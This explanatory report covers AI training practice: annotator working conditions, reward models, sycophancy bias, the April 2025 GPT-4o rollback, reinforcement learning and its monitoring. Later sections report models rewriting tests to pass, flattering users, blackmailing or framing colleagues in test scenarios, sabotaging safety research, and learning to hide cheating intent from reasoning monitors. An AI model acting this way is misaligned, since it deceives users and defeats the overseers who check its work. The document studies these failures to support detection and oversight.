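Training a chatbot to refuse requests about violence or abuse usually requires people to write such requests and judge the replies. Six people who did this work on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers, sued Scale in federal court in California on 17 January 2025, according to ClassAction.org's *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*. Epstein Becker Green's *Tasked with Troubling Content* lists depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress among the injuries alleged in the case, *Schuster v. Scale AI*. According to King & Siegel, the workers said they had to write prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological safeguards, and Scale disputed the claims.

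A group of Kenyan cases has gone further on whether the client can be liable as well as the vendor. The workers moderated Facebook posts for Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, rather than training a chatbot. But the business arrangement is the same, and Hellerstein (2023) found ChatGPT moderators among the Kenyan workers making similar demands (*In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*).

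Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner Meta in 2022. More than 180 others sued in 2023, after Meta closed the Nairobi operation. Meta argued that it had no base in Kenya and didn't employ the moderators. But a labour judge treated Meta as the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software, according to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both cases proceed. The larger group was seeking $1.6 billion, and Facebook and Sama defended their employment practices, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*.

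The courts have not yet decided whether the companies owe anything. In April 2026 a judge ordered a Meta director and several of Sama's witnesses to face cross-examination (Capital Business, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). The moderators dispute the director's statement that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing them. In November the campaign group The Oversight Lab called for compensation and tighter rules for outsourcing companies (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, 2026).

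The fictional developer's annotators may well use its labelling software and follow its guidelines. If a court elsewhere follows the Kenyan judge, the vendor contract won't keep the developer out of the lawsuit. The developer should pay for counselling, limit the hours anyone spends on such material, and let annotators refuse a task without losing work. It could also have a model sort the material first, so that people read only the items it can't sort reliably.

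### Monitoring, secrecy and users' conversations

On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts the number of freelancers on Outlier at more than 900,000 and argues that Scale's monitoring of them breaks European data protection law. According to a Reuters report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), up to 19 trackers allegedly follow workers. Some record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and researchers could turn the record into a video of a whole session. Workers also have to submit identity documents and a video of their face.

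Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). No regulator has found against it. The defence has a weakness, though, because consent under the GDPR must be freely given, and a worker who would lose the job by refusing may have no free choice. Scale could argue instead that it needs the tracking to prevent fraud, but it would then have to show that a less intrusive measure, such as hidden test questions, wouldn't be enough.

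Vendors also have secrets to protect from one another. In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor and a former Scale employee who had moved there, alleging that he took more than 100 confidential documents about Scale's customers. Mercor replied that it had no interest in Scale's trade secrets and had offered to have the files destroyed. A developer's guidelines and prompts could leak from its vendor in the same way, so the contract should restrict who can copy them.

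Users' privacy is easier to overlook. On a later project for Mercor, Katya rated what looked like real conversations with a chatbot, many of them with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. She checked whether the chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone. 凤凰网 doesn't establish whether those users had agreed to this review. A company may lawfully use human reviewers if it has a legal basis and tells people about it.

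The fictional developer would face a harder problem if it took prompts from the pharmacy chain's assistant. Customers' questions about their medicines are health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most personal data, and the chain's contract may forbid their use in training. Even with names removed, a message describing a rare illness in a small town may still identify the customer. The safest course is to ask annotators to invent similar questions, and to use real conversations only from customers who have explicitly agreed.

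On Katya's first project, her managers called the company whose model she was training only "the client". An annotator who doesn't know the developer's name can report problems, such as a patient's name or a dangerous instruction in the guidelines, only to the vendor. The developer could give annotators a confidential way to reach its safety staff without revealing its name. Its contract should also make clear that the duty of secrecy doesn't stop anyone from going to a regulator.

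## Building a reward model from the rankings

The fictional developer has 250,000 comparisons from its vendor, but reinforcement learning will produce far more answers than annotators could rank. The developer therefore trains a reward model to predict which answers the annotators would prefer. Engineers usually start with a copy of the model they trained on the demonstrations. They replace the part that outputs probabilities for the next token with one that outputs a single number, the score.

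### From comparisons to scores

Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of answer $A$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring $A$ to $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent. If $A$ scores 1 point more than $B$, the probability is $1/(1+0.368)$, or 73 percent, and a lead of 3 points gives 95 percent.

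Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. With $y_i^+$ as the answer the annotator chose in comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ as the one they rejected, the loss over $n$ comparisons is

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

Suppose the model scores $A$ 1 point above $B$. The loss for that pair is 0.31 if the annotator chose $A$ and 1.31 if the annotator chose $B$. The push on the scores equals the probability the model gave to the response the annotator did not choose, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Surprising rankings therefore change the model most, and some of them come from careless annotators.

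*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on score differences. Adding 10 points to every answer leaves all the probabilities the same, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself, and an auditor can't compare a 7 from March's reward model with a 7 from June's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the formula also can't represent ties or circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and that it reduces all of an answer's qualities to one number.

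### How a small bias gets in

Suppose the vendor's annotators see many pairs of equally accurate, equally clear answers, except that one answer in each pair praises the user's question. They choose the flattering answer 60 percent of the time. If $d$ is its lead in score, training minimises

$$-0.6\log\sigma(d)-0.4\log\sigma(-d)$$

This is lowest where $\sigma(d)=0.6$, which gives

$$d=\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx0.405$$

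Buying more comparisons from the same annotators would only make the estimate of 0.405 more precise, not reduce it. Flattery's lead can also outweigh correctness. If the annotators can barely tell a correct dose from a wrong one and choose the correct one 55 percent of the time, correctness adds only 0.20 to the score. If the two effects add up, a flattering answer with the wrong dose scores higher than a plain answer with the right one.

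*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the general case for sycophancy, which it defines as endorsing a user's false belief. The reward model's average preference depends on the average log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, over pairs in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it, where $p$ is the probability that the agreeing answer wins. Counting wins can mislead. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60 percent of the time in nine of ten such pairs, but only 2 percent of the time in the tenth because it is so dangerous. Agreement wins 54 percent overall, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model would on average score corrections higher.

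Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Reinforcement learning can then amplify the difference.

They suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share the mistake. They haven't tested this, but it would apply to any chatbot that learns from its users' thumbs-up ratings.

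### Choosing what the reward measures

The developer could replace its annotators with an AI judge, which costs much less. Shapira and colleagues think their results support such alternatives because these needn't inherit annotators' biases. But AI judges have their own biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial models with human judges. The models preferred the more sycophantic answer in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, and people in about half. A reward model that learned from an 80 percent preference would give flattery a lead of 1.39, more than three times what it would have learned from the vendor's annotators. Using several judges, as some methods in Yang and colleagues' survey do, helps only if they don't share the same bias.

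The developer must also decide whether to use one score or several. Separate scores for accuracy, safety and users' approval are easier to inspect, but someone has to choose how much each counts. Suppose the accuracy scorer scores a correct answer 1 point higher than a flattering wrong one, and the approval scorer scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If accuracy counts for 80 percent and approval for 20, the correct answer wins by 0.4. At 60 and 40 percent, it loses by 0.2, although neither scorer has changed.

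*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a comparison also leaves out the reason for the choice. A rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, makes the reasons explicit. For the parent who asked about ibuprofen, a pharmacist might give three points for asking the child's weight, four for staying below the leaflet's maximum and one for suggesting a call to a pharmacy. An AI judge then checks each item. Rubrics take expert time to write and cover only what the expert thought of. An answer that earned all eight points and also recommended aspirin, which is dangerous for children, would keep its full score.

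For cases where annotators disagree, Coyne distinguishes training the reward model on the majority's choice alone from training it on the share of votes for each answer. Seven of eleven annotators preferred the answer that named a dose. Trained on that share, the reward model would score that answer $\log(7/4)$, or 0.56, higher than the other. Trained on the majority's choice alone, it could keep reducing its loss by widening the gap, as if the annotators had been unanimous.

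Even a reward model that learns the correct share of comparisons each answer wins can favor an answer that does serious harm. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof that when preferences depend on something the reward model can't observe, and pairs are sampled evenly, the model ranks answers by how often they win rather than by their average benefit. Suppose six users in ten find a named dose slightly more convenient, a benefit of 1, while the other four have a kidney condition they didn't mention and would suffer a harm of 10. Naming the dose wins 60 percent of comparisons, even though its average effect is −3.4.

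### Testing the reward model

As a basic test, engineers count how often the reward model gives the annotator's choice the higher score on comparisons they kept out of training. The rate is unlikely to reach 100 percent because annotators disagree with one another. If two annotators agree on 75 percent of pairs, even a perfect predictor of the majority's view would match a single annotator at most about 85 percent of the time.

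This average can look good even when the reward model does badly on one subject. Two percent of the fictional developer's comparisons are about medicines. If the reward model is right on 40 percent of those and 76 percent of the rest, its overall accuracy is 75.3 percent, and a supervisor would hardly notice the 0.7-point difference from 76.

Breaking the results down by subject would reveal that problem, but not a bias that the annotators share. In pairs that differ only in flattery, a reward model that always picks the flattering answer matches 60 percent of the held-out choices and an unbiased one matches 50 percent, so the test would favour the biased model. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) studies reward models that exploit surface cues of this kind, which do predict the chosen answers in the training data.

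Testers can get around this by writing matched pairs that differ in one trait and asking new judges to compare them. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the trait, then rewrite that version to remove it, so that both versions in the pair were the model's rewrites. For each trait, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4 percent of the time, and more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

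All four reward models learned from the same public collection of comparisons. When only one answer in a pair used a list, the annotators chose that answer 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent, a slight preference that the models exaggerated.

The team then trained the reward models on extra pairs of answers in which the exaggerated one was ranked lower. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points on vagueness and 17.1 on jargon. It rose slightly on sycophancy, from 40.6 to 44.4 percent, because the reward models already favoured sycophancy less than people did and the training widened that gap. Their average scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed, so the benchmark evidently does little to measure these biases.

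Matched pairs can vary the prompt as well. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that a reward model's scores changed with demographic details irrelevant to the task, and that multiple-choice tests missed failures that appeared only in free-form answers. All these tests require someone to name the suspicious trait first. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for unknown traits by proposing an explanation for each score. It keeps an explanation as evidence of a possible bias only if the reward model ranks the pair differently than people do and changing the trait in either direction changes the score as predicted.

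Public benchmarks are better for comparing reward models than for deciding whether one is fit for use. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. The best model tested averaged 84.1 percent, but it scored 96.7 percent on safety and only 66.3 percent on following precise instructions.

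A reward model's average score was a good predictor of how useful it would be for picking the best of 16 answers. It was a much weaker predictor of results in reinforcement learning, where reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 performed similarly. Higher-scoring reward models often did worse if engineers had built them from a different model than the chatbot being trained. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can predict individual users' preferences, predicted later performance better than two rival benchmarks, but its rank correlation with the results of reinforcement learning was only 0.37, where 1 would be perfect.

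### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Its responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable.

OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account published on 2 May.

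The longer account describes a reward that combines signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and popular with users. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It suspected that user feedback had amplified the problem. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

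Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried it while others kept the old version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and launched it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, though OpenAI's rules already discouraged it and its staff had discussed the risk.

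OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. Someone would have to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, give hands-on testing more influence, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

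*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that people in the A/B test preferred answers from the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back daily. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, unless the discussion never became part of the formal review.

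The article also suggests that the withdrawal was less complete than it seemed. OpenAI went back to a March version called GG, which was one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained were too sycophantic. It didn't go back further because an older version would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Several families later sued the company over GPT-4o.

### Which decision was the error

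OpenAI calls the launch "the wrong call", but it made a more serious mistake earlier, when it changed the reward without a release test for a failure it already knew about. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. A test like that would have given OpenAI's testers a number to weigh against the A/B results. The launch decision was the last chance to prevent the harm, but managers often approve a release when the test results are good and a few testers feel vaguely uneasy, and they are usually right to do so.

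The A/B test could not have detected a model that had learned to please people, because OpenAI had added users' approval to the reward and then used users' approval to check the result. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) later showed how far approval and accuracy can diverge. In the experiment, nearly 400 people discussed policy with an OpenAI model or got its feedback on emails, with different versions of the model given different instructions. The version told to put accuracy first kept to the truth under pressure 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the version without special instructions, but users found it less respectful and less satisfying. However, users didn't rate the deliberately sycophantic versions significantly above the ordinary one, so the study doesn't show that more flattery always wins more approval.

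The engineers who added the feedback signal could have caught the problem most easily, by scoring a few hundred matched pairs under the old and new weightings before training anything. If the flattering response had scored higher in 60 percent of 300 pairs, the result would have been very unlikely to occur by chance. The testers noticed something, but they couldn't block the release. Outsiders had almost no chance to catch the problem beforehand, because OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance and gave little detail in its release notes about what had changed. OpenAI didn't name the person who approved the launch in either of its accounts.

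### Records for an outside reviewer

In June 2026 a group of US state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, quotes, it demanded documents on subjects including sycophancy, user engagement and company policies. ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) describes the investigation as concerned with customers' safety. An investigator who receives only the finished chatbot can't work out what its developer rewarded. These records would make that possible:

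| Record | What to keep | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Every scorer, rule, rubric and feedback signal, with its training data and guidelines | Whether users' approval was part of the reward |
| Weighting | How much each component counted, and how widely its scores varied | Whether a new signal outweighed an older one |
| Versions | A dated copy of each reward model, linked to the chatbot checkpoints trained with it | Which reward shaped the released model |
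| Tests | Results by subject and by trait, including failures | What the developer knew about a bias, and when |
| Sign-off | Who approved the reward and the release, on what evidence, and over whose objections | Who is accountable |

The spread of each component's scores matters because a component with a 10 percent weight can still dominate the total score if its scores vary twenty times as much as the others. For a model trained with DPO, which has no separate reward model, the reviewer needs the comparisons and the checkpoints from before and after DPO training. The change in an answer's probability between the two checkpoints serves as its score.

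The original comparisons are especially worth keeping because a reviewer can use them to rebuild the reward model. If each answer and its prompt come to 500 tokens, training once on all 250,000 comparisons takes about $10^{20}$ operations, which costs a few hundred dollars at the rates used for pretraining. The reviewer could rebuild the model without one group of annotators, or with an old weighting, and see whether the preference for flattery or named doses disappears.

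The sign-off should include testers' objections in their own words, with the reason for overruling them. If these are recorded only in a chat channel, the developer may have deleted them by the time a regulator asks.

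## Running reinforcement learning against the reward

The fictional developer now has a chatbot that responds to requests and a reward model to score its answers, so it can start reinforcement learning. The chatbot will write eight answers to each of 100,000 prompts, or 800,000 in total, and people will read very few of them.

### One round of training

Suppose the chatbot writes four answers to the parent who asked about ibuprofen, and the reward model scores them 2.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.0. The average is 1.0. The training program makes the two answers above the average more likely and the two below it less likely, in proportion to their distance from it. If $a_i$ is the lead of answer $y_i$ over the average, the weights move in the direction

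$$\sum_i a_i\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the change in the weights that raises an answer's probability fastest. The chatbot then answers the next prompts with its new weights.

GRPO and PPO dominate current practice, according to Yang and colleagues. GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for its group. PPO trains an extra model to predict how well the chatbot will score and rewards answers that beat the prediction. Both methods usually limit how far one round of training can change an answer's probability, so that a few lucky scores don't change the model too much.

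The score normally arrives only when the answer is complete, so every token in it gets the same credit. If a good answer contains one wrong sentence, training makes that sentence more likely too. Process reward models instead score each step separately, which is particularly useful in mathematics. They need far more labelling, and Yang and colleagues cite evidence that labels from a common automatic method are often worse than human ones.

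### The drift penalty

A reward model is most reliable on answers like the ones annotators ranked. If training moves the chatbot far from those, it may find strange answers that score well for no good reason. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With $P_0$ for the starting model and $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta}\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{P_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

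averaged over the prompts. The first term is the average score of the chatbot's answers. The second measures drift, and is zero if the chatbot still gives every answer the same probability as before.

At the best possible point, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{P^*(y\mid x)}{P_0(y\mid x)}$ must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

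$$P^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,P_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is the difference between their scores.

The vendor's annotators preferred flattering answers 60 percent of the time, which gave those answers a 0.405 lead in score. If $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{4.05}$, or about 58. A chatbot that flattered users half the time before training would do so about 98 percent of the time afterward. That change adds about 0.20 to the average score and incurs a penalty of only 0.06.

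The same annotators chose the correct dose over a wrong one 55 percent of the time. The table assumes that the chatbot initially gives the correct dose half the time and that the two effects add together.

| $\beta$ | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Flattery, if 50% before | Flattery, if 1% before | Correct doses, if 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 1.5% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 2.2% | 60% |
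| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 37% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% | 97% | 98% |

A supervisor who tested only accuracy would be pleased with the third row, where correct doses rise from 50 to 88 percent. Raising the penalty would limit the flattery, but also the improvement in doses. No value of $\beta$ limits only the flattery, so the developer has to correct the reward. Real runs usually stop before they reach this optimum, so the figures show the direction of change and are not a forecast. Some developers omit the drift penalty, as ByteDance did in DAPO, its 2025 method for training models to reason.

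### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gets to the same optimum without a reward model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford, who published it in 2023, started from the formula above and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{P^*(y\mid x)}{P_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. The difference can then go straight into the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives a loss for each comparison between a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$:

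$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{P_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{P_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

The developer can minimise this loss much as it would when training on demonstrations. DPO is cheaper and easier to run because the chatbot doesn't have to write any answers during training.

DPO doesn't remove the annotators' bias. If they choose flattery 60 percent of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the loss is again lowest when the odds of flattery are 58 times what they were. The supervisor also has two fewer chances to notice the bias, because there is no reward model to test on matched pairs beforehand and no stream of new answers to sample during the run. However, the training data is a fixed list that an auditor can read in full.

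The loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers. Training can widen that gap while making both answers less likely. The chatbot must then be writing other answers more often, possibly ones no annotator saw. Engineers should therefore track the probability of the chosen answers as well as the loss, and sample the chatbot's answers at several checkpoints.

### Rewards that a program can check

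In mathematics and coding, the developer often needs neither annotators nor a reward model, because a program can check the answer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes these checkable rewards as an extension of training on human feedback.

Checking programs make oversight easier. An auditor can read the program, rerun it on old answers and expect the same scores. Because the scores don't depend on an annotator's taste, a wrong answer gains nothing by flattering the user. If someone disputes a score, the developer can show which test the answer failed.

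But the program checks only what its author thought to check. The fictional developer could reward the chatbot for naming the dose on a leaflet. If the program looks for the right number anywhere in the answer, the chatbot can get full marks by listing six doses that include the right one. A stricter program could require a single number, but it still wouldn't detect that the chatbot should have asked about kidney disease.

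### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the developer didn't intend. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small coding task to measure it. The model has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 29, a correct solution is 3 × 8 + 5. The model gets one file with the puzzle and a blank for the solution, and another with the test that checks the solution.

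The model can edit both files, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, by rewriting the test so that every solution passes, or by changing the target to 16 and entering 3 + 5 + 8. The researchers could tell these apart because they separately checked each solution against the original puzzle, and they did not use the results in training.

Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, while the others got better at the puzzles. The team then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated on about 15,600 demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every demonstration that passed its test, a common way to filter such data, so the set included about 190 demonstrations (1.2 percent) in which o4-mini had cheated. After the second round of reinforcement learning, one model with 7 billion parameters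 cheated on more than 96 percent of puzzles, and its real success rate collapsed even as its reward rose.

The task was artificial, the models were small, and one of them, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, hardly ever cheated even after the same demonstrations. A developer could also prevent this particular trick by running its own copy of the test file. But an audit that samples training data could still miss the cheating, because an auditor who read 50 of those demonstrations would have had a better than even chance of seeing none.

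### Whether cheating spreads to other conduct

A model that cheats on coding tests is a nuisance to programmers, and Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that it can also be more dangerous elsewhere. Their models learned to cheat on coding tasks, then sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. At Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, Jose and Stastny reproduced the general effect in a much simpler setting (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026).

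Researchers trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. They then tested the model in unrelated scenarios. In one, it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for monitoring AI. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to give the AI a bigger role.

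Misaligned behavior rose at about the point in training when the model began to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. The researchers could also prevent this rise by telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable for the task, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but its scores on the other tests were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. One explanation is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to behave like one that breaks rules.

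Jose and Stastny then tried to instil that attitude in advance. They fine-tuned the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. When questioned, the model approved of reward hacking and defended this view against challenges. But reinforcement learning then made it more misaligned than a model without the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the model without the documents. An auditor should therefore be careful about using a model's stated opinions to predict how later training will change it.

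Anthropic designed the experiment to produce cheating, and a Claude model judged most of the results, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a commercial run. The remedy, inoculation prompting, is also uncertain. Jose and Stastny mention another group that repeated the experiment and found no measurable benefit from the prompting.

### Reward-seeking

A model can cheat without any notion of a reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a program that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game, which went in circles collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race. Reward-*seeking* means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. A reward-seeking model may still behave well. For example, it might not cheat on a test because it expects the grader, the process that scores its work, to detect the cheating.

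That makes reward-seeking hard to detect, since a model optimizing for its grader's approval gives the same answers as one optimizing to do the job properly, as long as the grader is right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training and made two copies of each. They fine-tuned one copy on artificial documents claiming that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other on artificial documents with those preferences reversed.

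Each copy then worked on a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was honest mainly when it predicted that honesty would score well. The team found a similar pattern on a task about falsifying records. They also measured harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks. There too, the grader's influence grew over the run, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

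The same method identified models that had learned to cheat. On one coding-style choice, swapping the grader's supposed preference shifted the behaviour of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average before reward-hacking training and by 86 points after it. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

All the evidence of growth over time comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The documents also affected honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets made promise-breaking much less common than before. The effect may not be general. vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result with a new model might mean only that the documents hadn't worked properly.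 It might also mean that reward-seeking depends on how a developer runs this stage.

### Why varied training might favour it

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, sets out a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as reward-seeking.

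Suppose a run has 1,000 training steps spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets about ten steps of practice, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards could be reinforced in all 1,000.

An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, explored this idea with a toy model in which each answer either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. Reward-seeking spread as the number of task types grew, even from a low starting level, provided that it gave some advantage on average and carried over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills did. Both conditions are open to doubt. One reader replied that habits tied to a particular kind of task might well lead to the best strategy sooner. The post also calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a model that reasons about reward.

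If the prediction holds, it will be inconvenient for developers, who vary the training tasks partly to stop models from relying on narrow tricks. The fictional developer shouldn't cut the variety because of this theory, but it could compare checkpoints from a narrow run and a varied run before committing to a large run.

### Watching a run

The average reward is the easiest measure to track, but it can mislead. In *Countdown-Code*, it rose whether the model was solving puzzles or rewriting tests. A supervisor learns more by plotting each component of the reward separately, along with the drift from the starting model and the length of the answers. If one of these jumps, the model may have found a new strategy, and somebody should read the answers from just before and after the jump.

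The best protection against reward hacking is a second measure that the training never uses. For code, the developer can hold back some tests. If the chatbot passes 95 percent of the tests it trains on but only 60 percent of the hidden ones, it's probably exploiting the first set. For the pharmacy questions, pharmacists could mark 200 answers from each checkpoint. The developer mustn't add these marks to the reward, or it will need another independent measure.

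Reading transcripts reveals problems nobody thought to test for, but a random sample has to be large to catch rare ones. Someone must read about 3,000 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one in a thousand. It makes sense to read the highest-scoring answers first, because successful cheating will be among them, and to have another model pick out suspicious ones.

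Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and some write explicitly that they intend to please the grader. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to elicit this, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Reading the reasoning therefore helps, but it misses some cases, and punishing bad reasoning can make it miss more. In 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker found that when they penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing so. Developers should generally use what they read in the reasoning to fix the task or the reward, and not score the reasoning itself.

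OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The first layer is a set of probes, small programs that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer and AI investigators come next, and people respond to what they find. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers found gaps in an earlier version of the system. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats monitoring as one of three methods, alongside fixed tests and audits in which someone tries to make the model misbehave.

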